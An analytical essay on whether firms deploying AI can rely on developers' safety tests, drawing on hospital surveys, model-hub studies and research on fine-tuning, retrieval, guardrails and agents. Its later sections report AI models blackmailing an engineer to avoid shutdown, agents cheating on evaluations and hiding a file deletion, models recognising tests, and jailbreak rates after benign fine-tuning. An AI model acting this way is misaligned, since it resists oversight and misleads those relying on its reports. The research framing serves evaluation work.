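In 2023 and 2024, US hospitals told the American Hospital Association what share of their predictive models they had evaluated on data from their own hospital or health system. These models mostly score patients for risks such as readmission or a fall. They are older and narrower than foundation models but, like them, usually come from an outside supplier.

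Paige Nong and her team analysed 2023 survey answers from 2,425 hospitals. About 65 per cent used predictive models. Of these, 61 per cent had evaluated them for accuracy and 44 per cent for bias, according to the University of Minnesota's summary of the research, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025). *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal brief (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), gives much higher figures for 2024, at 82 per cent for accuracy and 74 per cent for bias.

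Most of that difference comes from how the researchers counted. The federal headline figures include any hospital that tested at least a few of its models. The brief also gives the share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models, and the 2023 share is close to Nong's figures.

| Share of hospitals using predictive AI that tested it locally | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy, at least a few models | 80% | 82% |
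| For accuracy, all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| For bias, at least a few models | 73% | 74% |
| For bias, all or most models | 44% | 57% |

Hardly any more hospitals tested in 2024 than in 2023, but those that did tested more of their models.

These hospitals clearly did not leave testing to the first adopter, contrary to the strictest version of the theory. But the survey did not record whether they tested before buying, so they may still have copied each other's purchases. A hospital could choose the same model as its neighbours and test it a year later, which might protect patients but could not have affected the choice.

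The wording of the question may also make the number of separate tests look higher than it is. A chain of twenty hospitals that evaluates a model once, centrally, could answer yes twenty times, because the question accepts evaluations that use data from the "health system". In 2024, 76 per cent of hospitals in chains had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, against 41 per cent of independent hospitals. Chains probably have more staff for this work, but some of the gap could come from counting one test many times. The results also rely on one person's answers at each hospital, usually the head of IT, and only 51 per cent of hospitals responded. Among respondents, 15 per cent did not know whether anyone had evaluated their models for accuracy.

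Hospitals that use the most popular electronic-record vendor test their models more than other hospitals do. This goes against the idea that hospitals treat a supplier's large customer base as evidence that its products work, and so test less. According to the brief, 80 per cent of the vendor's users had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy in 2024, compared with 52 per cent of hospitals with other vendors. That 28-point gap was up from 16 points in 2023. Chang and colleagues did not adjust this comparison for size or wealth, and larger hospitals test more anyway. Popularity might still discourage testing among otherwise similar hospitals, but any such effect is not strong enough to show in the raw figures.

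Nong's team found that better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to evaluate them than hospitals that used models from outside developers. This is consistent with the worry that buyers inherit their suppliers' claims, but a simpler explanation could be that hospitals with money and technical staff can both build models and test them.

### Testing habits and speed of adoption

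In the same 2024 survey, hospitals reported whether they used generative AI inside their electronic health records. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports, from 2,174 responses, that 31.5 per cent of hospitals already used it and 24.7 per cent planned to within a year. The rest planned to use it later, had no plans to, or did not know.

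They then compared how thoroughly the hospitals in each group tested their predictive models. They counted three practices (checking accuracy, checking for bias and monitoring after launch) and credited a hospital with a practice if the hospital applied it to most or all of its models.

| Testing practices for predictive AI | Already used generative AI | Planned to within a year | Later, never or unsure |
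|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 19% | 52% |
| One | 61% | 18% | 21% |
| Two | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| All three | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Hospitals with one evaluation practice adopted generative AI fastest. Those with none mostly did not adopt it, and those with all three were as likely to be planning to use it as to have started. Everson and colleagues compared only hospitals that had adopted it or would within a year, adjusting for size, ownership, finances and record vendor. Among these, those with all three practices were 12.1 percentage points less likely to have started already than those with one (95 per cent confidence interval, 4.5 to 19.6). The paper's summary is that hospitals with less robust evaluation were more likely to be early adopters. This holds when comparing one practice with three, but hospitals with none were also slower than those with one.

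In these hospitals, the most thorough testers were somewhat more likely to follow. This does not fit well with the simplest cascade, in which the firms that test go first and the firms that copy follow. Everson and colleagues suggest that these testers are cautious organisations that could adopt early but want stronger evidence first. If so, they may be learning from others' results while still planning to run their own tests, which is close to what a regulator would want. However, the survey measured their testing habits with predictive models, not whether they tested the generative tool. It was also a single snapshot, so it cannot show that careful testing delayed any hospital's adoption.

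Adoption of generative AI varied with the supplier of a hospital's record system. Nearly half of hospitals using Epic, the market leader, already had generative AI in their records, compared with about 16 per cent of Oracle's customers and 14 per cent of Meditech's. After adjustment, Epic's customers were 21.9 percentage points more likely than Oracle's to have adopted it or to plan to within the year. Hospitals that already got predictive models from their record vendor were also 22.4 percentage points more likely to have started using generative AI rather than still be planning to.

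Hundreds of hospitals take up similar tools at about the same time, and many have not tested their existing models thoroughly. They could all be responding to the same vendor's offer without watching one another, even though this would look like herding from outside. The vendor figures therefore support the compatibility explanation. They fit less well with the idea that each hospital independently discovered the merits of one tool, although Epic's tools may simply have been better than its rivals'.

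*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77 per cent of 2,203 hospitals used generative AI in 2025, which it described as more than double the 2024 rate. Part of the increase comes from a wider definition. The 2024 figure covered only tools inside the record system, which 61 per cent of hospitals used in 2025. That is still nearly double the 2024 rate, but only about five points above the 56 per cent that had either adopted such tools by 2024 or planned to within a year. On this measure, most hospitals seem to have done roughly what they said they would, and those with no plans to adopt could account for only a small part of the growth.

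Despite Epic's lead, many hospitals using generative AI had more than one source for it. Among these hospitals, 85 per cent had tools from third-party developers, 61 per cent had tools from their record vendor, and 29 per cent built some themselves, probably by adapting commercial models. The most common use, at 73 per cent of all hospitals, was drafting clinical notes from recordings of visits. Richwine and colleagues give no testing rates for any of these tools, so the best figures on testing cover predictive models, even though hospitals have adopted generative models faster.

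### Imitation or a common cause

Everson and colleagues say that "social, institutional, and mimetic processes" probably helped drive adoption, along with hopes of reducing burnout and seeing more patients ("mimetic" means that organisations imitate one another). In support they cite earlier research, including a 2002 article by Tingling and Parent on imitation in evaluating technology. Their own survey did not ask hospitals whose example they had followed.

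To measure imitation, a study would have to show that one firm's adoption makes another's more likely, apart from anything that affects both. Two hospitals in the same city may adopt the same AI scribe because one copied the other, or because the same salesperson visited both. If hospitals near an adopter tend to adopt later, that pattern fits either explanation. An event that changed one hospital's choice without directly affecting its neighbour, such as a merger that forced it onto a different supplier, would help separate the two. If the neighbour then changed too, imitation would be a better explanation.

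*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to make adoption decisions for 300 simulated firms over 300 simulated days. The firms receive information about their peers' behaviour, and the researchers deliberately included pressure from information cascades. With insurance against AI losses available, 84.4 per cent of firms end up using AI, compared with 75 per cent without it. Any copying among these firms reflects the instructions and information the researchers gave them, so the simulation can show what imitation would do but is no evidence about real purchasing committees. The insurance result may still be useful to someone designing a policy, if the assumptions about firms are roughly right.

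### Popular models and better ones

Popularity that has little to do with merit is a classic sign of a cascade. Researchers can look for it on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models, because anyone can see the download counts and test the models. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) reports that 0.0015 per cent of the site's more than two million models, or roughly 30, account for 95 per cent of downloads.

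Kahana and colleagues examined whether the most downloaded models are also the best. They tested more than 2,000 models from four families: two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Within a family, every model is a fine-tuned version of the same original and costs the same to run. Each model answered 2,500 questions on science, common-sense reasoning, general knowledge, coding and mathematics. The researchers called a model a "hidden gem" if it was outside the top 1 per cent of its family by downloads, inside the top 1 per cent by performance, and better than every popular model in the family.

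They found such models in every family and for every kind of task. One little-used version of Llama answered 96 per cent of the mathematics questions correctly, compared with 83.2 per cent for the popular version. The figures for Mistral were 80.7 and 40.6 per cent. The gains in overall performance were smaller, from 0.8 points for the larger Qwen to 14 for Mistral. The 0.8-point gain could be luck, because it is the best result from several hundred models on one set of questions, but luck could hardly explain Mistral's 14-point gain.

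Users therefore do not reliably settle on the best model, so real quality cannot fully explain the concentration. This doesn't show that they are in a cascade, because they might have lacked useful evidence even if they had never seen what others chose. More than 90 per cent of the hidden gems had no documentation of the strengths that made them stand out, and finding them meant testing hundreds of candidates. With an average of ten questions per candidate, most of the standard search methods that Kahana and colleagues tried on Qwen and Llama did worse than taking the popular model. Their own method did better, but it is new.

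Taking the popular model was also a fairly good choice. Most uploads are poor or broken. A Llama version picked at random answered 60.1 per cent of all the questions correctly, the popular one 71.3 per cent and the best one 74.7 per cent. The popular version therefore gave about three-quarters of the possible improvement over a random pick. For the larger Qwen the share was about 96 per cent, and for Mistral just under half. A user with no time to search might reasonably choose the official release even if Hugging Face hid every download count.

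These tests measured only capability, not whether a model would help a fraudster. A version of Llama that is better at arithmetic may be more or less likely to do so. Someone who chose the official release because its developer had tested it for safety might therefore have been right to pass over a more capable version.

An earlier study, *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025), also found only a weak link between popularity and performance. The researchers correlated the download ranks of the 500 most downloaded sentiment-analysis models, which classify a text as positive, negative or neutral, with their accuracy on tweets, Amazon reviews and financial news. Without further training, the correlations ran from about 0.1 to 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect match. After the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same data, most correlations were slightly negative, though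 on the hardest examples they were weakly positive.

Some of this mismatch probably comes from differences in what users need. One of the study's examples of an overrated model, german-sentiment-bert, ranks 12th by downloads and 266th by performance on easy tweets. Those tweets were in English, so the model's users may have chosen very well. Kadasi and colleagues mention popularity bias as one possible cause, but they also acknowledge that people may value a model for a specific task or for its ease of integration.

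They also found that about 88 per cent of the models' authors overstated performance in the model card, the short document that describes a model. About 96 per cent gave no information about bias, risks and limitations, so most of these models came with no safety claim for a deployer to inherit.

Hugging Face users can easily copy other users' choices by sorting models by downloads or likes. But *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 66,909 models, found that popular models also come with more information, including longer model cards, more code examples and more links to papers and code. A classifier using mainly features like these, together with the number and size of the files, could tell a popular model from an unpopular one about 86 per cent of the time. This correlation cannot show whether good documentation attracts users or developers write more of it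 once a model has users.

Downloads are also a poor count of adopters. Wu and colleagues point out that downloads include automatic retrievals by other software, so one busy system can look like many separate decisions. Likes, which people give deliberately, correlate only moderately with downloads (0.36). An experiment that hid the counts from some users would test for copying much better than either number.

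### What managers report about testing

Few downloads turn into products with customers. For firms that make serious use of AI, the recent evidence on testing comes largely from surveys by companies with an interest in the results. HFS Research's *Reliable AI at scale requires trust engineering, not legacy QE* reports a June 2026 survey of 101 quality and technology leaders in the United States. HFS conducted the survey in partnership with QualiZeal, which sells software-testing services and benefits if readers conclude that firms test too little.

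Of these firms, 57 per cent had generative AI in production, but only 31 per cent had a formal framework for validating AI in production. Accuracy was the most common measure, used by 88 per cent, while 46 per cent measured safety and resistance to attack. Only 3 per cent did not validate AI behaviour in production at all, and nearly three-quarters had staff review samples of output by hand. About half relied on user feedback and incident reports to find problems after launch. Only 14 per cent used an external audit or third-party assessment.

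A random sample of 101 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and this one may not have been random. Still, the gap between 88 and 46 per cent is too large to be explained by sampling error alone. Firms may be checking what they know best and inheriting the rest from the developer. But the survey had no question about why firms left safety out, so the reason could also be copying, lack of money or simple neglect.

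A larger survey by IBM's research arm and Oxford Economics asked 1,000 senior executives in 16 countries about dependence on suppliers between February and April 2026. IBM sells AI systems and promotes the "AI sovereignty" that its report recommends. Frontier Enterprise's *Enterprises vulnerable amid limited control, rising AI dependencies* reports that 71 per cent of the executives said switching their main AI vendor or model would be difficult. This supports compatibility as a reason for staying with a popular model, but it does not explain why firms choose one in the first place, and a firm can also be stuck with an unpopular supplier.

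The same executives also gave evidence against uniform choice, with 73 per cent describing their use of several AI vendors as intentional. But when asked what drove this variety, 69 per cent cited business units making independent decisions and 69 per cent cited geographical needs, so much of it may have been unplanned. Independent decisions should still add separate evidence, but how much depends on whether the vendors differ, since different vendors' products can run on the same foundation model. Of the executives, 91 per cent did not fully understand their organisation's dependencies across vendors, models and infrastructure.

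### Firms that switch to cheaper models

The clearest evidence that firms do not simply copy one another comes from US companies that moved some work from well-known American models to Chinese ones. In a joint report published on 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China concluded that American businesses choose Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American systems.

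AI models differ widely in price. In July, Fortune (2026) put the price of a million tokens of output, about 750,000 words, at $50 for Anthropic's Fable, $15 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and about $0.87 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. By then, Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, had halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and to models from another Chinese developer, Z.ai. Such price differences give a firm a good reason to switch even if it doesn't know of any other firm that has.

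The chairmen drew their evidence from documents and briefings provided by Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The evidence included internal evaluation records, so at least some of this adoption involved testing. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had deployed 25 model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. A firm that simply copied the market leader would not have tried so many models.

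Other firms have compared models too. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Thomson Reuters had moved document-review work from Claude to an in-house model derived from Alibaba's Qwen. The legal software company Harvey built a model on Kimi K3 and announced that the model outperformed American frontier systems, including Fable 5. Harvey has a product to sell, but it had to run a test to make that comparison.

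These cases also limit how much compatibility can explain, because an early choice of model need not last, at least for simple tasks. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. This estimate is more useful than the 71 per cent figure in IBM's survey because it separates uses that tie a firm to a model from uses that don't.

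Price and performance still do not rule out copying as an explanation. The chairmen call the three case studies "illustrative, not exhaustive" in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), and all three companies are technology firms with unusually skilled engineers. A company that has to explain itself to Congress would also rather cite cost and quality than admit that it followed a competitor. Some of these choices were easy to copy, because Airbnb's chief executive talked publicly about using Qwen in 2025 and Coinbase's described his savings on social media in June 2026. Readers of that post learned about a result as well as a choice, so they had more reason to follow Coinbase than a company that had only announced an adoption, but the result concerned spending, not safety.

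The switching also does not show whether the earlier choice of American models was a cascade. A competitor more than fifty times cheaper would tempt firms with good evidence of their own as well as firms that had copied others. A better test would be how firms respond when a small safety problem with a popular model becomes public and the model's price and performance stay the same.

Companies may also skip tests because a model is cheap, even when they are not copying other adopters. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says that companies chasing lower upfront costs will "ignore security and safety issues". This is one expert's opinion, and the evaluation records suggest it is too sweeping. But if he is right about some firms, they would skip the tests even if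 they were the first to adopt.

Finally, a firm can end up on the same model as its competitors without knowing it. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main in-house model in Cursor, on a base model from Moonshot AI. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the congressional report, this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. Until then, other firms could not have copied Anysphere's choice, because they could not see it. Meanwhile, Cursor's customers had begun to depend on a Moonshot model that they had not chosen and probably had not tested.

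## Why a developer's test results may not hold in a deployer's system

A Cursor customer who had known that Composer 2 contained a Moonshot model, and had read every safety result Moonshot published, would still have learned only about the base model, not the product Anysphere built on it. A safety claim covers a named version in a stated configuration, and most changes a vendor or deployer makes to a model alter one or the other. Some of these changes do little harm, but others do a lot. In one experiment, giving a model five Wikipedia paragraphs with each harmful question raised its rate of unsafe answers from 0.3 to 9.2 per cent.

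### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the result is, strictly speaking, not the model the developer tested. A model refuses harmful requests largely because of safety training, in which the developer adjusts the weights to discourage unsafe answers. The model uses the same weights for everything else it does, so a vendor that trains it further on customer-service transcripts adjusts them again, and nothing in that training rewards the model for keeping its refusals. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of refusals as a case of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose an old skill while learning a new one.

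Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the new training data is harmless. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that harmless, commonly used datasets could have this effect, though less than harmful data did. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews earlier research reporting that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely damage a model's safety. A vendor can use a toxicity filter to remove harmful examples from its training data, but the filter would not flag the harmless ones that also weaken safety.

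*Unforgotten Safety* describes experiments in which researchers fine-tuned two small models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on harmless tasks involving school mathematics problems, code, and judging whether a text was positive or negative. Attacks on the models succeeded more often afterwards, and more often still when the researchers mixed some harmful examples into the training data.

The largest effect comes from models that take speech as input. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), researchers fine-tuned three of these models on harmless recordings and then tried to jailbreak them, or get harmful answers despite their safety training. The success rate rose from single digits to as much as 87.12 per cent, the worst result across three models, four datasets and two benchmarks. The researchers had also filtered the recordings for proximity, which in this line of research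 usually means closeness to harmful material. Fine-tuning on a bank's calls about lost cards should therefore do less damage, though its fraud team's calls might do more because so many callers describe scams.

Safety may also be harder to restore than to lose. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained on a narrow set of face images. When they asked it about an unrelated picture, it described a skydiving scene that wasn't there, and an AI judge gave the answer a misalignment score of 95. After further training on harmless data, the model's answer was judgmental and full of stereotypes, and scored 55. A single example can't establish a rate, but the researchers conclude that such retraining restores only part of the lost safety.

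Much of this work used small or old models, and a frontier model of 2026 might lose less of its safety. Some evidence also suggests that safety can survive further training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of its own models, found that improvements from better safety training persisted through another stage of training. But that later stage was also meant to make the models less harmful, so the finding offers little evidence about what happens when a vendor trains a model on fee disputes.

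Harvey and Thomson Reuters face this problem with the models they derived from Chinese ones. A fine-tuned model can beat frontier systems at legal work, as Harvey says its own does, and still answer some requests that the original model refused. Nobody would know this without running a safety test after the fine-tuning.

### Retrieval

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) changes a model's input but not its weights. This could plausibly help, since a model that answers from vetted documents should be less likely to make things up. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested the idea in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, a study for the financial data company Bloomberg.

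The researchers asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions from nine existing datasets. Each model answered once from its own knowledge and once with the five most relevant paragraphs from English Wikipedia, which it was told to use as its only source. In a third version, the model could use both, which made almost no difference. Llama Guard 2, a safety classification model, labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The researchers also checked the Wikipedia paragraphs, and counted a set of five as unsafe if two AI judges agreed that at least one paragraph was unsafe.

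| Model | Unsafe answers, no documents | Unsafe answers, safe documents | Unsafe answers, unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
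| Mistral-V0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Eight of the eleven models became much less safe when they were given documents. Harmful documents explain only a small part of this, because just 5.3 per cent of the sets of paragraphs contained a harmful answer to the question. About 82 per cent of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came when all five paragraphs it was given were safe.

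An and colleagues read a sample of these answers. Sometimes the model put harmless information to harmful use. Given a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS, one model produced advice on using GPS to evade the police. In other cases the model ignored its instructions and added harmful material from its own knowledge that it had not revealed when given no documents. The researchers suspect, but haven't confirmed, that safety training teaches a model to refuse a bare question, whereas a request to summarise sources looks like a different kind of task. This fits their finding that a single document was enough to change a model's behaviour and that more documents made it worse.

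The kinds of harm changed too. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers in 7 of 16 risk categories without documents, mostly about unlicensed legal work, malware and personal financial advice, and in all 16 with them. A deployer that relied on the first result and concentrated its own checks on those seven categories would have missed the other nine. Prompts that jailbroke a model without documents tended to fail once documents were present, so a developer's list of known attacks may be the wrong one for testing a retrieval system.

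The invented bank has some reason to be less worried, because its fee schedules contain little that a model could turn into advice on evading the police, and all eleven models tested are now old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of unsafe answers barely changed when documents were added, and its successors may be just as robust. But a test without documents would not have shown this difference between models, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B all gave unsafe answers 0.3 per cent of the time. With safe documents, the two Llama models gave unsafe answers about eleven times as often as Claude did. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) now provides a benchmark for this setting, but it does not use the bank's own documents.

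### Risks specific to an industry

A safety result can also fail to hold even if the model is unchanged, because the deployer's industry may define a harmful answer differently. Most people would call a general chatbot helpful if it suggested which shares to buy, but a broker's chatbot that did so may break the rules on fair and suitable advice. AILuminate, a widely used general benchmark, accepts specialised financial advice if it comes with a disclaimer, but a disclaimer might not satisfy a broker's regulator.

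*Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a companion study from Bloomberg, lists risks for investment firms and their suppliers, including passing on confidential information, suggesting trades and describing strategies that amount to market abuse. The researchers then tested four off-the-shelf guardrails on 10,400 inputs from exercises in which staff tried to make financial AI systems misbehave. At least three trained people labelled most of the inputs, and the majority decided each label. In total, 5,898 inputs were labelled unsafe.

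In their default settings, the guardrails caught between 7 and 22 per cent of the unsafe inputs and between 1 and 12 per cent of the systems' unsafe answers. The test was partly unfair, since the guardrails' makers had trained them to spot violence, hate and criminal planning, and most of Bloomberg's categories lie outside that. Gehrmann and colleagues therefore also looked at the one category that the guardrails were clearly supposed to handle, which covers subjects such as violence, weapons and self-harm. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of violations that a guardrail catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

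| Guardrail | F1 score on its maker's own test | F1 score on similar content in finance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| AEGIS | 0.76 | 0.58 |

All three guardrails did worse than in their makers' tests, and their order reversed. The makers used different test sets, so their scores were not properly comparable, but a buyer with no other information would probably have compared them anyway and picked the guardrail that turned out to do worst.

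Adding descriptions of the missing risks to the guardrails' instructions did not solve the problem. ShieldGemma then caught 35 per cent of unsafe inputs instead of 10, but it also flagged 32.8 per cent of 649 ordinary business questions, which is too many for any firm to run a service. Even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate is high when malicious requests are rare. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, a guardrail with that rate would block about 100 innocent requests for every malicious one it caught.

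These figures come from people who were trying to cause problems, and they cover capital markets, not retail banking. The hypothetical bank would need its own list of risks, such as quoting the wrong overdraft rate or telling a customer that a disputed payment is final.

### Tools and instructions

In a chat, a model can do harm only through what it tells somebody, but an agent can also delete a file or send a payment, often during a long task that nobody is watching. Training a model to refuse harmful requests in conversation may not teach it to avoid harmful actions when it works as an agent.

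Anthropic found this gap in its own models. In 2025 it published tests in which models from several companies, acting as agents in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues investigated why Claude 4 did this and concluded that the main cause was that nearly all of its safety training had consisted of conversations without tools. Such training had been enough when people mostly used the models for chat.

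In one experiment, researchers took training conversations that contained harmful requests, added descriptions of tools and made the system prompts more varied. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for answering them. Models trained on some of these altered conversations improved faster on the agent tests than models trained only on the originals. The effect was small but clear. The experiment concerned training, so it is indirect evidence about deployment, but it suggests that good results in chat are a weak basis for trusting a model as an agent.

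In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story was called something other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that an unfamiliar name separates the model from the character that its safety training gave it. Sonnet 4 is an old model and the scenario was fictional, but vendors routinely give assistants their own brand names, and few would think to retest the model after doing so.

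Vendors usually try to control an agent through written instructions. Kouremetis (2026) tested how well this works in *Every Model Cheats*, a study by the security company Dreadnode. He gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts for cheating, such as searching the web for a published solution. With no instruction against it, 33 per cent of attempts involved cheating. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, the overall rate fell to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more when told not to. Among the rest, some cheating moved from searching the web to probing the test equipment. A vendor that copied these instructions from another firm could therefore make its own agent behave worse, depending on which model it uses.

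Agents also misbehave outside tests. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue, lists 44 cases so far in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions, and 25 of these involved both overreach and deception. The rate of such incidents can't be calculated from the catalogue because nobody knows how many tasks agents have completed without one.

### Hosting

Two companies can host the same open weights and still offer different systems. One may quantize the weights more heavily. They may also format conversations differently before passing them to the model, cut off long inputs at different points or add their own default system prompts. Any of these differences could affect a borderline refusal, even if the two hosts gave identical answers to ordinary questions.

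Safeguards probably matter more. A developer's classifiers run on servers, separately from the model's weights, so a firm that downloads the model or rents it from a third party loses that protection unless the host provides its own. A deployer cannot tell how large these differences are from the developer's documents, but it can measure them by sending the same prompts to each host. Those measurements may become outdated, because hosts update their systems and sometimes break them.

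Testing a model without its safeguards can also make it look more dangerous than the product on sale. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, tested OpenAI's models, with their cyber safeguards off, on breaking into a simulated company network. AISI warns that the results don't reflect performance in public deployment. Turning the safeguards off was the right way to find out what the models can do, but a firm that took the results as a description of the product would overestimate how readily it attacks networks.

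### Tests that a model recognises

A test result can also fail to carry over when nobody has changed the system, because the model may behave differently in a test than in real use. If it behaves better when it detects signs of a test, the developer's results will overstate how well it behaves in the deployer's system.

In May 2026 Anthropic published a method for turning a model's internal activity into readable text. According to a summary by monkfrom.earth, a personal blog, the method indicated that Claude recognised 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, as evaluations, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of real conversations on claude.ai. Claude rarely mentioned this in its written reasoning.

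The figures don't show that Claude behaved differently when it recognised a test, but they do allow a rough estimate of how much recognition could matter. If a model never misbehaved when it recognised a test, and recognised 26 per cent of tests regardless of the question, testing would understate its misbehaviour by about a quarter. That is small next to the effects of retrieval in the Bloomberg study. If it recognised 95 per cent of tests, under the same assumptions, the measured rate would be a twentieth of the true one. Elaborate moral dilemmas are probably easier to recognise as tests than coding problems are, so the 95 per cent case may be closer to the truth for some safety evaluations.

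A developer can produce a similar distortion by training on material that resembles the test. Kutasov and colleagues did this deliberately, generating thousands of dilemmas like those in their agent tests and training a model on good responses to them. The best version cut the model's misbehaviour on the tests from 22 per cent to about 3 per cent, and more data brought it to about 1 per cent. But on separate audits that covered other situations, the model was hardly better than before. Anthropic had used such data to train Claude Sonnet 4.5 but not Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, and a customer comparing the two models on blackmail alone would have seen almost no difference. Yet Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike the training data.

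### Reputation and rankings

A firm that can't run its own tests might rely on the developer's reputation or a model's place in a ranking, both of which provide some information. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method. Each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of every variant. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

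The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a buyer who trusted those two names would have done well. Google's models varied widely: Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent and the older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Hospitals and banks often describe their choice by naming the company, but the company's name can be a poor guide to how often a particular model cheats.

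Choosing the most capable model does not protect a firm either. AISI reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. According to CyberScoop, a model's tendency to cheat in AISI's cybersecurity tests was unrelated to its capability. The researchers think the tendency comes from how developers train the models. Cheating also inflates measures of capability. In Kouremetis's study, models passed 41.5 per cent of challenges under ordinary instructions but solved only 26.1 per cent honestly.

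Similarly, a high place in a general capability ranking doesn't mean that a model is good enough for a particular firm's work. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index, and has also begun to grade models by hand on tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, even though the two named in the title top the index.

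Models with similar overall scores can also have different strengths. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the leaders on Epoch's tasks in October, an average of 65 per cent each. The two models scored 164 and 166 respectively on the index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that GPT-6 Astra was ahead overall but three points behind Fable 5.1 on software engineering. A firm that wanted a model for coding would have had reason to prefer Fable 5.1, despite its lower overall score.

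Epoch measured the quality of work rather than safety. Its tasks are a good example of local validation because they are as specific to Epoch as a bank's are to the bank. Another firm should apply the method to its own tasks rather than rely on Epoch's scores.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, for many risks, testing more configurations could never be enough for developers, because whether an output does harm often depends on information that isn't available to the model.

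Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a dangerous link or attachment. The email itself may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment, much as a colleague's would. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model has no access to. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. If a developer makes it more cautious, it will refuse some honest requests and still help some criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, for example in email scanners.

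A customer might ask the bank's assistant to help write a message asking a relative for money by tonight. The person asking could be a customer in trouble or a fraudster using a stolen account, and the request would be worded the same way. The bank can check whether somebody logged in from a new device an hour ago, but Anthropic can't, and no test it runs in advance will show which of the two is asking.

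Narayanan and Kapoor mostly limit their claim to misuse, and say it applies less strongly to accidents, bias and hidden instructions in text. They also allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should always refuse to make because they are harmful however they are used. They don't think aligning or testing models is useless.

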